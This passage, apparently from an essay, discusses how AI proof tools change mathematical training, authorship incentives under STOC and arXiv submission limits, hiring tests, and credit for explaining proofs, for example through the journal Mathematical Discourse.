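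Students can learn a great deal from solved problems, but the credit system requires new results because a thesis has to contain something original. Universities could therefore preserve much of the training by awarding doctorates for understanding, for example through a long oral examination on a difficult theory that the student had rebuilt from its main ideas. Students would still miss practice at choosing problems and at being stuck without knowing whether an answer exists. Advice for doctoral students that symplectic geometers published in October puts choosing problems first. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, summarizes their main principle as keeping authority over which questions matter and personally checking every result that AI produces. Checking is hard for beginners, though, because they learn it by doing the kind of work that the machine now does for them.

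### One person with machines, or a group

So far the new tools seem to favor finding proofs alone with machines, because a single model can combine fields that used to require a co-author. STOC's submission rules also favor working alone, while arXiv's favor collaboration. STOC counts a paper toward every author's limit of five, so four people who write everything together can submit five papers in total, while four who each work alone with AI can submit twenty. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes arXiv's new limit of two submissions a month and notes that papers submitted by a co-author don't count. Four regular co-authors can therefore post eight joint papers a month, while someone working alone can post two.

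The new hiring tests also favor individuals, or at least people who can explain a whole paper. A specialist who contributed one difficult lemma to a team of five may do badly in a chalk talk about the rest. Etingof and Gerovitch, however, would count joint work in a candidate's favor, and the labs they propose would work as groups. Nobody has yet reported how such a lab performs.

Groups have more to offer in understanding and explaining proofs. In October, Tao announced a public project in which volunteers annotate and correct OpenAI's papers, much as others later did with Masullo's draft. This kind of work earns little credit, because hiring committees look for theorems. Kathryn Mann, Akshay Venkatesh and Rachel Webb are trying to change that with *Mathematical Discourse*, a journal they founded in 2026 that publishes videos of research talks. Mathematicians can now list a good explanation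 among their publications, as they would a paper. Reviewers judge each talk on its clarity, novelty and interest, according to the journal's *About* page.

There is hardly any evidence yet on whether mathematicians have started to work alone more often. Of the first 24 papers on the STOC list, eight have a single author, and the average is 2.3 authors. The sample is tiny, and the earliest submissions may not be typical. Somebody could count the authors of all 1,665 papers in an afternoon, and comparing the counts with those for accepted papers from earlier years would give a rough answer. A better answer would also need the disclosure statements, to show whether the people working alone are the ones using AI.
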